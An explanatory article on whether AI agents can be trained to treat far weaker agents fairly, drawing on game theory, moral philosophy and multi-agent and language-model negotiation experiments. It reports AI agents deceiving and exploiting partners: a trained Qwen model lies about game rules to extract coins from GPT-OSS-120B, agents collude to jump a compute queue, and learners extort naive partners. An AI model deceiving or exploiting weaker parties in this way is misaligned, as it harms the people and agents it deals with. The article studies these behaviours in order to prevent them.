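# Training AI agents to treat far weaker agents well in shared environments

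## What counts as a weaker agent, and what counts as treating it well

An AI agent is a program that observes an environment and chooses actions in it to pursue a goal. Many agents share their environment with people or other programs whose abilities often differ greatly from their own. When one party is far better than another at achieving its goals in that environment, the first is the *strong agent*, the second is the *weak agent*, and the difference between them is the *capability gap*. Ordinary training teaches an agent to raise its own score, so it gives a strong agent no reason to leave anything for a weak one unless doing so raises that score. Researchers have proposed several ways to change this, and each assumes some view of what the weak agent ought to get.

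The problem can be illustrated with Gathering, a simple video game that Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. Two players walk around a small map and pick apples, which are worth one point each and grow back after a while. Each player can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player from the map for a set time. Hits earn no points, and their only benefit is that the remaining player has the apples to itself. Suppose one player aims well and plans ahead, while the other can barely walk towards an apple. The stronger player can remove the weaker one and take all the apples, or it can pick alongside it, and in both cases its score counts only the apples it picks.

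Agents built on language models face the same choice in less playful settings. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), several agents competed for a limited supply of cheap computing time and could pay a fee to jump the queue. Two agents could end up fast-tracking each other while the rest waited, although nobody had told them to.

### The environment as a game

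The players in Gathering learn by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The agent tries an action, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its *policy*, the rule that takes it from what it observes to what it does, so as to collect more reward over time. When several agents act in one changing environment, the standard model is the *Markov game*. It consists of a set of states (in Gathering, where the players and the apples are), a set of actions for each player, a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the present state and everyone's actions, and a separate reward for each player. Player 1 learns to maximise the expected value of

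*r*₁(0) + γ*r*₁(1) + γ²*r*₁(2) + …

where *r*₁(*t*) is player 1's reward at step *t*, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Player 2's rewards appear nowhere in this sum. If player 2 starves, player 1 loses nothing, unless the starving changes what player 1 itself collects.

In a *social dilemma*, each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all lose if all do so. When two players each choose to cooperate or defect, the game has four possible payoffs. Each player gets R when both cooperate and P when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets T (for temptation) and the cooperator gets S (for sucker). Leibo and colleagues count the game as a social dilemma when R exceeds both P and S, when 2R exceeds T + S (so that steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other), and when players have a motive to defect, which can be greed (T > R), fear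 (P > S) or both. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) measures greed as T − R and fear as P − S. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, both equal 1.

No single action in Gathering counts as defecting, so Leibo and colleagues found the four payoffs by experiment. They trained some players where apples were plentiful and a hit removed a player only briefly, and these players learned peaceful policies. Others trained where apples were scarce and a hit removed a player for a long time, and they learned aggressive policies. The researchers then matched the policies against each other and averaged the rewards. Most of the settings that were social dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas.

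This analysis uses the same payoffs for both players. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives each player its own T, R, P and S, and calls a dilemma asymmetric when any of the four differs between players. If a strong agent and a weak one face a dilemma, it will nearly always be asymmetric.

### Five ways of being weaker

A weaker agent may have fewer actions or less effective ones. Demir and colleagues tested this in Harvest, a ten-player game in which apples grow back only near unpicked apples. Five players had an ordinary beam and five had a wider one. Players trained only on their own rewards ended up in general conflict, and those with the wider beam fought more effectively.

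An agent can also be weaker because it has less information. Huang and colleagues list the risk that a negotiator that knows its counterpart's constraints will tailor its offers to extract as much as it can. The two negotiators may have identical moves and skill, and differ only in that one knows the other's limit.

Poor planning and slow learning are easy to confuse, since both look like a lack of cleverness. Planning concerns how far ahead an agent looks when it chooses, whereas learning speed is how quickly experience improves its policy. In Gathering, firing the beam brings a reward only later, when the player can pick apples undisturbed, and Leibo and colleagues found that players fired it more readily when their training gave more weight to later rewards. Players with larger neural networks also fired it more readily, because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples.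 Players that trained from a larger store of experience became less aggressive, which Leibo and colleagues explain by suggesting that extra experience improves dodging more than aiming. If the same holds between unequal players, a slow learner might be worse mainly at dodging, but this is a guess. Leibo and colleagues report no matches between players that learn differently, and Demir and colleagues leave differences in learning ability to future work.

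An agent can also be weaker in that it cannot retaliate. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures living among humans, so inferior in body and mind that they could never make us feel their resentment. He thought humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but we would not "lie under any restraint of justice with regard to them". He held that justice exists because it is useful, and that restraint towards such creatures would be of no use to their masters.

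The payoffs support the same conclusion. If the weak player in Gathering has no beam, it cannot defect, so the strong player never gets the outcome P. It chooses between R and T, and T is larger. The strong player still has greed as a reason to defect, but no longer fear. It doesn't face a dilemma anymore, because defecting gives it a higher payoff, even though that isn't the choice we want it to make.

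An agent can be weaker in some of these ways and not in others. For example, a person may plan and learn far more slowly than a program but still be able to switch it off.

### Exploitation and its baselines

In moral philosophy, exploiting someone means taking unfair advantage of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) distinguishes this from the innocent sense in which a chess player exploits a weakness in an opponent's defence.

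In game theory, the *exploitability* of an agent is the amount that a best-responding opponent could gain against it. A rock-paper-scissors player who always plays rock is maximally exploitable, since an opponent who notices will win every round. A player who picks at random with equal chances is not exploitable at all. Exploitability measures how well an agent is defended, not how it treats others, so a strong agent could have an exploitability of zero and still take everything from every weak partner it meets.

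Exploitation needs a measurable definition for use in training or testing. An agent exploits another party when it gains by leaving that party worse off than a stated baseline. Three baselines are available, and they lead to different conclusions about what counts as exploitation.

Suppose an orchard yields up to 100 apples a day. If the two agents cannot agree on how to share it, they waste much of the day firing at each other, and the strong agent ends with 40 apples and the weak one with 10. What each agent gets without a deal is called the *disagreement point*. Using it as the baseline for good treatment rules out very little, since any deal that leaves the weak agent more than 10 apples passes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a standard counterexample, in which a hiker lost in the desert pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. The hiker is better off than with no sale, but the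 sale is considered exploitative because the hiker is worse off than with a fair one.

One account of the fair deal is the *Nash bargaining solution*, which John Nash proposed in 1950. It is the division that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point, which is what each would get without a deal. If every apple is worth the same to its owner as the last, and the strong agent gets *x* of the 100, the product is (*x* − 40)(90 − *x*), which is largest at *x* = 65. A deal saves 50 apples, and each party gets 25 of them on top of its fallback, so the strong agent ends up with 40 + 25 = 65 and the weak one with 10 + 25 = 35. By this baseline, a strong agent that leaves the weak one 30 exploits it by 5 apples. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026) uses the Nash solution in this way to score language models that negotiate with one another.

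Now suppose the strong agent threatens to keep the weak one off the map all day unless they reach a deal. Standing guard would lose the strong agent as many apples as it gained, so its fallback stays at 40, but the weak agent's fallback drops to 0. A deal now saves 60 apples. Each agent gets 30 of them on top of its fallback, so the "fair" division becomes 70 and 30. The strong agent gets 5 more apples than it would have without the threat, even though it never carried out the threat and shared exactly as the formula prescribes.

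In general, with fallbacks *s* for the strong agent and *w* for the weak one, the weak agent gets (100 + *w* − *s*)/2. Every apple that the strong agent can knock off the other's fallback is worth half an apple to it in the final deal. It can even profit from a threat that would hurt itself, so long as the threat would hurt the weak agent more:

| Fallbacks (strong, weak) | Apples saved by a deal | Nash division (strong, weak) |
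|---|---|---|
| 40, 10 | 50 | 65, 35 |
| 40, 0 | 60 | 70, 30 |
| 34, 0 | 66 | 67, 33 |

In the last row, the strong agent would lose 6 apples if it had to carry out its threat, but it still ends up with 2 more than it started with.

Need also reduces the weak agent's share, though less crudely than threats do. Suppose the fallbacks are again 40 and 10, but the first extra apples matter much more to the weak agent than later ones, so that its gain in utility is the square root of its gain in apples. The Nash solution then gives it about 27 apples instead of 35. How a party came to be needy makes no difference to the formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a traveller who, after a burglary, must sell a phone at once. With time it might fetch $1,000. The traveller will now take $100, the only buyer will pay up to $200, and the Nash price is $150. The Nash solution divides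 only what lies above the fallbacks, so any power the strong agent has over the fallbacks also gives it power over the result.

One response is to disallow fallbacks that rest on threats. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, gives two reasons. Such fallbacks assume that a party can commit to carrying out its threat, which people often cannot do, and rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion anyway. The first reason is weaker when the strong agent is a program, because its designers may be able to fix its policy in advance. Treutlein also notes that telling extortion from fair trade depends on naming a default outcome, which is itself in dispute. John Rawls objected that Nash bargaining rewards threat advantage. Studtmann (2025), in *Justice as Optimific Bargaining*, answers this objection by having the parties choose the highest possible disagreement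 points and treat them as rights. That would equalise bargaining power, but only if something makes the strong agent respect those rights.

In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) rejects both the outcome of non-cooperation and the threat point as starting points for bargaining. He argues that the starting point must rule out bettering oneself by worsening the situation of others. To judge whether I have worsened your situation, Gauthier compares it with the outcome "that you would expect in my absence" (quoted in Lehning, 1990, *Right constraints*).

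Suppose the weak agent, though slow, would pick 45 apples a day if it were alone in the orchard with nobody firing at it. The Nash division reached without any threat gives the strong agent 65 apples and the weak agent 35, which leaves the weak agent 10 apples worse off than if the strong agent had never arrived. A share of 30 is 20 above the disagreement point, 5 below the original Nash solution and 15 below this absence baseline. The absence baseline is attractive because no threat can change it.

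This baseline also has problems. If the strong agent had planted the orchard, the weak agent alone would pick nothing, so a single apple would be enough to meet the baseline. Lehning stresses that Gauthier's starting point accepts the inequality that comes from unequal natural abilities. The baselines of two agents can also conflict when they draw on the same stock. If the strong agent alone would pick 90 apples and the weak agent alone would pick 45, no division of 100 can match both. Gauthier permits worsening another's situation when necessary to avoid worsening one's own. Read literally, this exception might let the strong agent drive the weak one out to get back to its 90. But Gauthier also derives a right to use one's own powers, which driving the weak agent out would seem to infringe.

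Aiming for equal rewards may not avoid these problems. Demir and colleagues tested it in a version of Harvest where five players earned 0.5 per apple and five earned 1.5. One existing method, which penalises players for unequal rewards, penalised the low earners so heavily for falling behind that they stopped moving. Under another, the low earners aimed their beams at the high earners because that narrowed the gap. Demir and colleagues therefore judge each player's reward by where it falls between that player's worst and best rewards so far, which removed the incentive to attack. But this takes each player's range as given, much as Nash takes the fallbacks as given, so a weak agent with a low maximum counts as doing well when it reaches it.

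### Not harming, sharing fairly, helping

Gauthier distinguishes worsening someone's situation from failing to better it. A strong agent avoids harming a weak one as long as it doesn't worsen the weak one's situation. In training, this becomes a limit on the strong agent's conduct, and to set the limit a designer must estimate what the weak agent would have had without the strong one. This is easy in a simulator, where the designer can remove the strong agent and run the game again. It is harder in a market or a hospital, where events can't be rerun.

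Sharing fairly concerns what the two parties gain together. The designer needs a measure of each party's gain, and fallbacks that do not come from the strong agent's own threats. The Nash solution is practical here because rescaling either party's utility leaves the division unchanged, so nobody has to decide whether an apple means more to one agent than to the other. Fair sharing can require less of the strong agent than not harming does. In the orchard example, the Nash division gives the weak agent 35 apples, while not harming it would require giving it 45.

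Helping means spending effort or giving something up so that the weak agent does better than it otherwise would. The strong agent needs some idea of the weak agent's goal. Giving apples to a weak agent that is trying to reach the far side of the map, for example, does not help it. Without knowing the goal, the strong agent can protect the weak agent's *empowerment*, a measure of how much an agent's own actions determine its future states.

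Helping a weaker agent also doesn't remove the need for limits on harm. Hume's powerless creatures might live well, but they would keep their possessions only with humans' permission, and only compassion and kindness would restrain those humans. Training that rewards help but sets no limit on harm leaves a weak agent in much the same position, because the strong agent can offset what it takes one day by giving something on another.

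## Why reciprocity protects the weak only while they can retaliate

*Reciprocity* means cooperating with a partner that cooperates and punishing one that doesn't. A designer can use it without giving the agent any concern for others or deciding what they deserve. If two agents meet repeatedly and each can punish the other for defecting, each may earn more by cooperating. But a weak agent may be unable to punish a stronger one.

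### What self-interested training does to language models

Unlike the players in Gathering, which began training with no habits, language models start with habits learned from human writing and from training to be helpful. These habits might keep them cooperative even when further training rewards each model only for its own score. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues tested this in three two-player games of ten rounds each (*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, 2025).

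One game is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The researchers called the actions A and B so that a model could not simply recall the famous game. In another game, Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both players know all the values. Each player states how many of each item it wants, and if they ask for more than there is, they receive items in proportion to their demands. Their combined total is highest if each asks for what it values more, but each gains by asking for everything.

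The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. The players divide ten coins, and each privately holds rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends a message, then both state their demands. Afterwards both see the hands, so each can tell whether the other lied. If both demand all ten coins, each gets five, worth 50 to one player and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5 per player. If the player with the losing hand asks for nothing, the other gets 100, an average of 50 per player. Since each player holds the winning hand about equally often, both gain over time from honesty and restraint.

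Piche and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families by having each play against itself, with each side rewarded only for its own score. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every model's payoff started above the mutual-defection level and gradually fell to it. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy players before falling back, while the Llama and Gemma models started low and went straight to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the trained models told each other the truth about their hands but still demanded all the coins.

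The researchers also trained a small Qwen model, with 7 billion parameters, against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. The Qwen model did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to exploit the larger model in Trust-and-Split, and the gap between their rewards widened from then on. Sometimes it lied about the rules, claiming when it held scissors against rock that scissors beat rock and that the other player should therefore ask for less. GPT-OSS-120B went along with this, and used its reasoning for arithmetic instead of considering whether its partner was lying. A single run against another fixed model, GPT-5 nano, showed the same pattern after about 150 steps.

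Although both players had the same moves, the larger model was the weak agent in these matches because its weights were fixed while its opponent could learn from every game. Any model with fixed weights has this disadvantage when someone trains another agent against it.

Being nicer doesn't help a model in this position. Piche and colleagues trained some players with a simple prosocial reward, the sum of both players' rewards. These players averaged 49.9 with one another, almost the maximum. Against greedy players they got 17.5, while the greedy players got 50.6. They cooperated whatever their partner did, so the partner lost nothing by being greedy.

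The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why a conditional cooperator fares better than an unconditional one. A defector facing a partner that always cooperates gets a payoff of 5 in every round, while cooperating would get it 3. If the partner instead plays *tit-for-tat*, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's last move, the defector gets 5 once and 1 in every later round. A player that cares enough about later rounds therefore does better by cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner.

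### Training that takes the partner's learning into account

Ordinary training seldom finds tit-for-tat because it treats the partner as a fixed part of the environment. Punishing a partner usually lowers the learner's reward at first and raises it later only if the partner changes its behaviour, a possibility that ordinary training leaves out. *Opponent shaping* is training that takes the partner's learning into account.

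Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the idea with a method called LOLA. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the parameters of the two agents, meaning the adjustable numbers that determine their policies. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ to raise *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂), its expected return given both policies. A LOLA learner changes θ₁ to raise

*V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

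where Δθ₂ is the next step the partner would take if it were an ordinary learner improving its own return. That step depends on θ₁. If agent 1 punishes defection, the partner's next step will be towards cooperation, which is good for agent 1, and so LOLA rewards agent 1 for punishing.

Foerster and colleagues compared ordinary learners with LOLA learners in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that pays each player −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98, close to the payoff for constant defection. Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06, and 81% of LOLA learners played tit-for-tat, compared with 21% of ordinary learners.

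In another match, between unequal partners, a LOLA learner averaged −1.28 and an ordinary (naive) learner −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners playing each other, who averaged −1.99 each in the same set of trials. But the LOLA learner gained 0.71 and its partner only 0.45, and Foerster and colleagues describe LOLA as a way to exploit a naive learner.

LOLA also assumes that the other side is an ordinary learner, even when it is another LOLA learner. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", since each agent acts as though it could shape its partner without having to adapt itself. LOLA's computation also grows with the square of the number of parameters, which Piche and colleagues consider impractical for language models. They used a method that needs less computation, which *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) had introduced for small networks.

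Advantage Alignment assumes that the partner is trying to maximise its own return, and that it chooses an action more often the more that action is worth to it. The method works with *advantages*. An agent's advantage at step *t* is how much better the actions taken at that step are for it than what it could expect on average from that situation. Ordinary training makes an action more likely in proportion to the agent's own advantage, *A*₁(*t*). Advantage Alignment replaces that number with

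*A*₁(*t*) + βγ · [γ*A*₁(*t*−1) + γ²*A*₁(*t*−2) + …] · *A*₂(*t*)

The first term, *A*₁(*t*), is ordinary self-interest. The sum in square brackets is positive if agent 1's recent steps went better than expected, and the most recent steps count most. *A*₂(*t*) is the partner's advantage, which is positive when what is happening now is good for the partner. β sets how much the added part counts, and β = 0 gives ordinary training. γ is the discount factor from the previous section.

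The sign of the added part depends on the agent's recent experience and on what its present action does to the partner:

| Agent 1's recent experience | Action is good for the partner | Action is bad for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | More likely | Less likely |
| Worse than expected | Less likely | More likely |

Suppose β = 1 and γ = 0.9, and cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for agent 1 and +3 for the partner. If there has been only one previous step and it went 2 better than expected, the total is −1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 2) × 3 = 3.86, and training makes cooperation more likely. If that step went 2 worse than expected, the total is −5.86, and training makes cooperation less likely. Duque and colleagues found that agents trained this way in the Prisoner's Dilemma behave much like tit-for-tat, although nobody programmed that strategy into the method.

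Piche and colleagues then applied the method to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. These are the average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split:

| Player A | Player B | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Always cooperative | Always cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Always cooperative | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
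| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Always cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The trained model loses little to greedy players and does fairly well with models like itself, although two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play. When the researchers trained a new, self-interested model against a fixed Advantage Alignment player, the new model learned to cooperate because cooperation brought the highest reward.

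In the last row, which matters most for weak agents, a player that reciprocates got more than a partner that never retaliates. The difference in this game is small compared with the variation between runs, but it was larger in Split No-Comm (134 against 102.7). Those partners could have retaliated but never did, and a partner that is unable to retaliate would look the same to the agent.

The mathematics supports the same conclusion. The partner's advantage, *A*₂(*t*), appears in the update only because the partner's future choices affect agent 1, not because agent 1 has come to care about the partner's welfare. In the derivation, the added term starts out as the value to agent 1 of what the partner does, multiplied by agent 1's influence over it. If nothing the partner does affects agent 1's return, this term averages out to zero, and only ordinary self-interest is left. This is an inference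 from the derivation, not an experimental result.

### How much power to punish is enough

The power a weak agent needs can be worked out exactly for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the weak agent plays *grim trigger*: it cooperates until the strong agent defects, and then punishes it in every later round. Let γ be the strong agent's discount factor, which can also stand for the probability that another round follows. If the strong agent always cooperates, it earns

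R + γR + γ²R + … = R/(1 − γ)

If it defects now, it earns T once and the punishment payoff P in every round afterwards, which comes to T + γP/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good when

R/(1 − γ) ≥ T + γP/(1 − γ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives R ≥ T − γ(T − P), and therefore

γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the strong agent's discount factor must be at least 2/4 = 0.5. Here P is what the strong agent gets when an equally capable partner punishes it. A weak partner does less damage, so the strong agent's payoff under punishment is higher, and it has to be more patient before cooperation pays:

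| Strong agent's payoff while punished | Lowest γ at which cooperation pays | Expected number of rounds at that γ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 2.8 | 0.91 | 11 |
| 3 or more | None | – |

The last column treats γ as the chance of another round. When punishment leaves the strong agent 2.8, it has reason to cooperate only if the two agents expect to meet at least about eleven times. At 3, punishment leaves it as well off as cooperation did, so it keeps what it gained by defecting and has no reason to cooperate, however patient it is. Piche and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9 for the Prisoner's Dilemma. If that game went on forever, 0.9 would be enough for cooperation when punishment leaves the strong agent 2.7, but not when it leaves it 2.8.

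Weak punishment is a more serious problem than a bigger temptation. Both raise the threshold, but a bigger temptation never rules out cooperation on its own. With P back at 1, raising T from 5 to 21 brings the threshold to 0.9, and a patient enough agent would still cooperate.

Poor information has a similar effect. If the weak agent takes *d* rounds to notice that it has been cheated, the strong agent collects T in each of them, and the same reasoning gives γ*ᵈ* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With the original payoffs and a delay of five rounds, the threshold for γ rises from 0.5 to 0.87. The weak agent must also be willing to carry out its threat. If fighting back would leave it worse off than putting up with the treatment, a strong agent that understands this can ignore the threat.

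No amount of patience would make reciprocity protect Hume's creatures, because they could never make humans feel their resentment. In section III of the *Enquiry*, Hume adds that humans living among them would command them rather than form a society with them, since society requires some degree of equality. Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, identifies the missing condition as a rough equality of power.

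The philosopher Annette Baier points out in *Hume on Resentment* that Hume's creatures have both understanding and feeling, since they can obey, give up possessions and resent their position. But the conventions that create duties of justice come from the interests of rough equals, so the creatures neither help make those conventions nor benefit from them. Similarly, in self-interested training, a partner's interests influence the strong agent's policy only through the partner's ability to affect that agent's reward.

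### When only one side can extort

Reciprocity can also grow out of *extortion*, which in game theory means rewarding a partner just enough to keep it cooperating while taking most of the gains. Suppose a strong agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates every other round as long as the weak agent always cooperates, but defects permanently if the weak agent ever defects. The weak agent averages (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5 per round, which is more than the 1 it would get from mutual defection, so a patient weak agent accepts. The strong agent averages (3 + 5)/2 = 4.

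*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) showed how mutual extortion can turn into cooperation. The agents were sequence models, networks that predict what comes next in a history, as language models do. Each agent adjusted to what its partner had done so far within a game of 100 rounds, and training changed its weights between games.

To study the process in stages, Weis and colleagues first trained an agent against many fixed strategies chosen at random. The agent learned to identify what sort of partner it had during a game and switch to the best response. This left it open to extortion, because a partner could change the agent's behaviour by changing its own. When the researchers froze this agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to force it into unfair cooperation and took the larger share of the reward.

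Two of these extorting agents were then trained against each other. Each tried to make cooperation the other's best response and adapted to the other's pressure, so both cooperated more as a game went on. Training reinforced this behavior, and over many games their policies became more cooperative too.

The whole process also ran without separate stages. Weis and colleagues had agents play half of their games against random fixed strategies and half against another learning agent, without telling them which was which. These agents ended up cooperating. When the researchers told them which type of partner they faced, or trained them only with other learning agents, they defected. Without a varied set of unidentified partners, the agents had no reason to learn to adapt during a game, so there was no adaptation for extortion to exploit.

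If only one side can extort, the process should stop at the stage where the new agent exploits the frozen one. This is an inference, because both players always had the same two moves and the same payoffs, and the frozen agent was weaker only in that it could not learn between games. The match between a LOLA learner and an ordinary learner supports the inference, since the side that could shape its partner did better. A weak agent that learned slowly might eventually learn to retaliate, but an agent with no effective way to punish could not.

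One-sided extortion can take the weak agent's average below 1.5. If the strong agent cooperated in only slightly more than one round in three, the weak agent would average barely more than 1 and the strong agent about 4.3. A very patient weak agent would still do slightly better by accepting. Extortion therefore tends to push the weak agent's payoff towards its disagreement point, which threats can lower further, as in the orchard.

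### Contracts, mediators and reputations

A weak agent that can't punish might rely on an institution instead. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several institutions using six language models from 2024 and 2025. The models played four social dilemmas under instructions to maximise their own points. Without any institution, all the models except the oldest, GPT-4o, almost always defected.

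The researchers then changed the games in four ways. Under repetition, the same players met again and remembered the last three rounds. Under reputation, players changed partners every round and saw the new partner's record. Under mediation, players could let a third party decide for them according to a published plan, such as cooperating if every player delegates and defecting otherwise. Under contracts, players could agree on payments that depended on what each of them did. The models themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts.

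In the results below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates:

| Institution | Average of all models | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.14 | −0.13 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Reputation, with the records of past partners too | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.24 |
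| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.14 | 0.45 |

Contracts and mediation raised the average score most, but also produced the widest gaps between models. GPT-4o did worst under both, and gained less from mediation than from repetition alone. Tewolde and colleagues report that it sometimes identified handing over its decision as the best move, then randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable". Gemini 3 Flash scored 1.14 under contracts, where a score above 1 means that a model got more than it would have if everyone had cooperated. In one game where full cooperation gives each player 10, Gemini averaged 10.9 under contracts, while Qwen3-30B, a smaller model, averaged 6.1. An institution may protect a weak agent badly if the agent doesn't fully understand it.

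Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which users gradually switch to the models that score best. Cooperation rose to nearly 1 under repetition, mediation and contracts. This is encouraging for cooperation among capable agents, but it is less evidence that weak ones are protected, because the weaker models' share of the population shrank. Against the final population, GPT-4o would have scored 0.25 under mediation and 0.37 under contracts.

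The theory also gives no guarantee for a weak agent that can only cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues prove that mediation and contracts can each sustain an outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game, where no player gains by changing only its own behaviour. Repetition and reputation with full records can each do the same if another round is likely enough. The proof uses strategies like grim trigger, which punish defection. But a strong agent whose partner can only cooperate already gets T = 5 by defecting, and mutual cooperation would give it only 3. It doesn't prefer mutual cooperation, so the theorem doesn't apply to that outcome.

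A contract could still help a little, since the weak agent can give the strong one points in exchange for cooperation. Cooperation raises their combined total from 5 to 6, which leaves 1 extra point to share. If the weak agent gives up 2.5 of its 3 points, the strong agent ends up with 5.5 and the weak one with 0.5, which is also the Nash bargaining solution when the fallbacks are 5 and 0. Both gain, but the weak agent gives up most of the benefit of being treated fairly. The contract also works only if something holds the strong agent to it, as the software did in these experiments.

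Punishment by other agents could do more to protect the weak agent. In the threshold formula, P is whatever the strong agent gets after it defects, no matter who punishes it. If other agents lower P from 3 to 1, a discount factor of 0.5 is again enough to sustain cooperation, even though the weak agent still can't retaliate. Reputation is meant to work this way, with later partners punishing an agent for how it treated earlier ones.

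The models in *CoopEval* punished defection but did not reward cooperation. In the reputation setting, they defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, so a strong agent would have gained little by treating a weak one well.

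## How language models bargain with weaker counterparts

A strong agent and a weak one may meet only once, to settle a price, so neither can punish the other later. Suppose a seller would sell a bicycle for anything above $30, and a buyer would pay up to $80. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale, and their combined gain is always $50. If they care only about money, the Nash bargaining solution is the midpoint, $55.

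A strong seller might get $70, which leaves the buyer $10 better off than with no sale but $15 worse off than with an even split. Whether the seller has exploited the buyer depends on which comparison is used. Many experiments with unequal language models make neither comparison and report only which side got the better price.

### Stronger models get better prices

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine language models negotiate the prices of real cars, houses and electronic devices. Both sides saw the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew its budget. The seller was told to maximise its profit and the buyer to get the largest discount. They exchanged messages for up to 30 rounds.

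To measure what a capability gap costs, the researchers first matched two copies of DeepSeek-R1, one of the best negotiators in their tests, and then replaced one copy with a weaker model. They compared 39 cases in which every pairing had reached a deal:

| Buyer | Seller | Average discount from retail | Average price compared with two strong models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.11% | – |
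| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.99% | +2.09% |
| Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.14% | +2.09% |
| Qwen-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.08% | +1.10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.35% | −14.13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen-7B | 13.09% | −7.62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen-14B | 11.27% | −6.94% |

Weak sellers lost much more than weak buyers. The last column shows falls in price, although Zhu and colleagues describe them as lost earnings. Profit falls faster than price because the seller's cost stays the same. If an item retails at $100 and costs the seller $70, a discount of 6.11% leaves a profit of $23.89, while one of 17.35% leaves $12.65. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so the most expensive properties dominate the last column.

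Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, found similar gaps among six newer models. In one of their games, a seller with a cost of 40 met a buyer who valued the item at 60, and each model played 120 games in each role. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that tended to get more than its opponents in both roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well as a seller but badly as a buyer, and GPT-4.1 mini did poorly as both. GPT-4.1 mini had scored close to GPT-4.1 on general benchmarks but was well behind it in bargaining.

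Larger models do not reliably bargain better either. Zhu and colleagues found that larger Qwen models got better deals than smaller ones, but this does not hold across model families and games. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026), a Granite model with 3 billion parameters beat models with 24 to 70 billion in a game where the best strategy is always to bid what the item is worth. Llama models were among the best at a game about competing firms, but did not reach the top three in Chicken, where each player gains by holding firm only if the other gives way. The stronger agent in one negotiation can therefore be the weaker one in another.

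Unlike these experiments, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) led to real trades, and it is the main evidence on them. Sixty-nine employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, each received a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and an agent then traded for each of them on the office messaging system without consulting them again. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, and nobody knew who had which. Participants carried out the 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, that agents had made in one of the all-Opus markets.

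For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was only $12. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. Anthropic notes that the estimated price differences may be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities.

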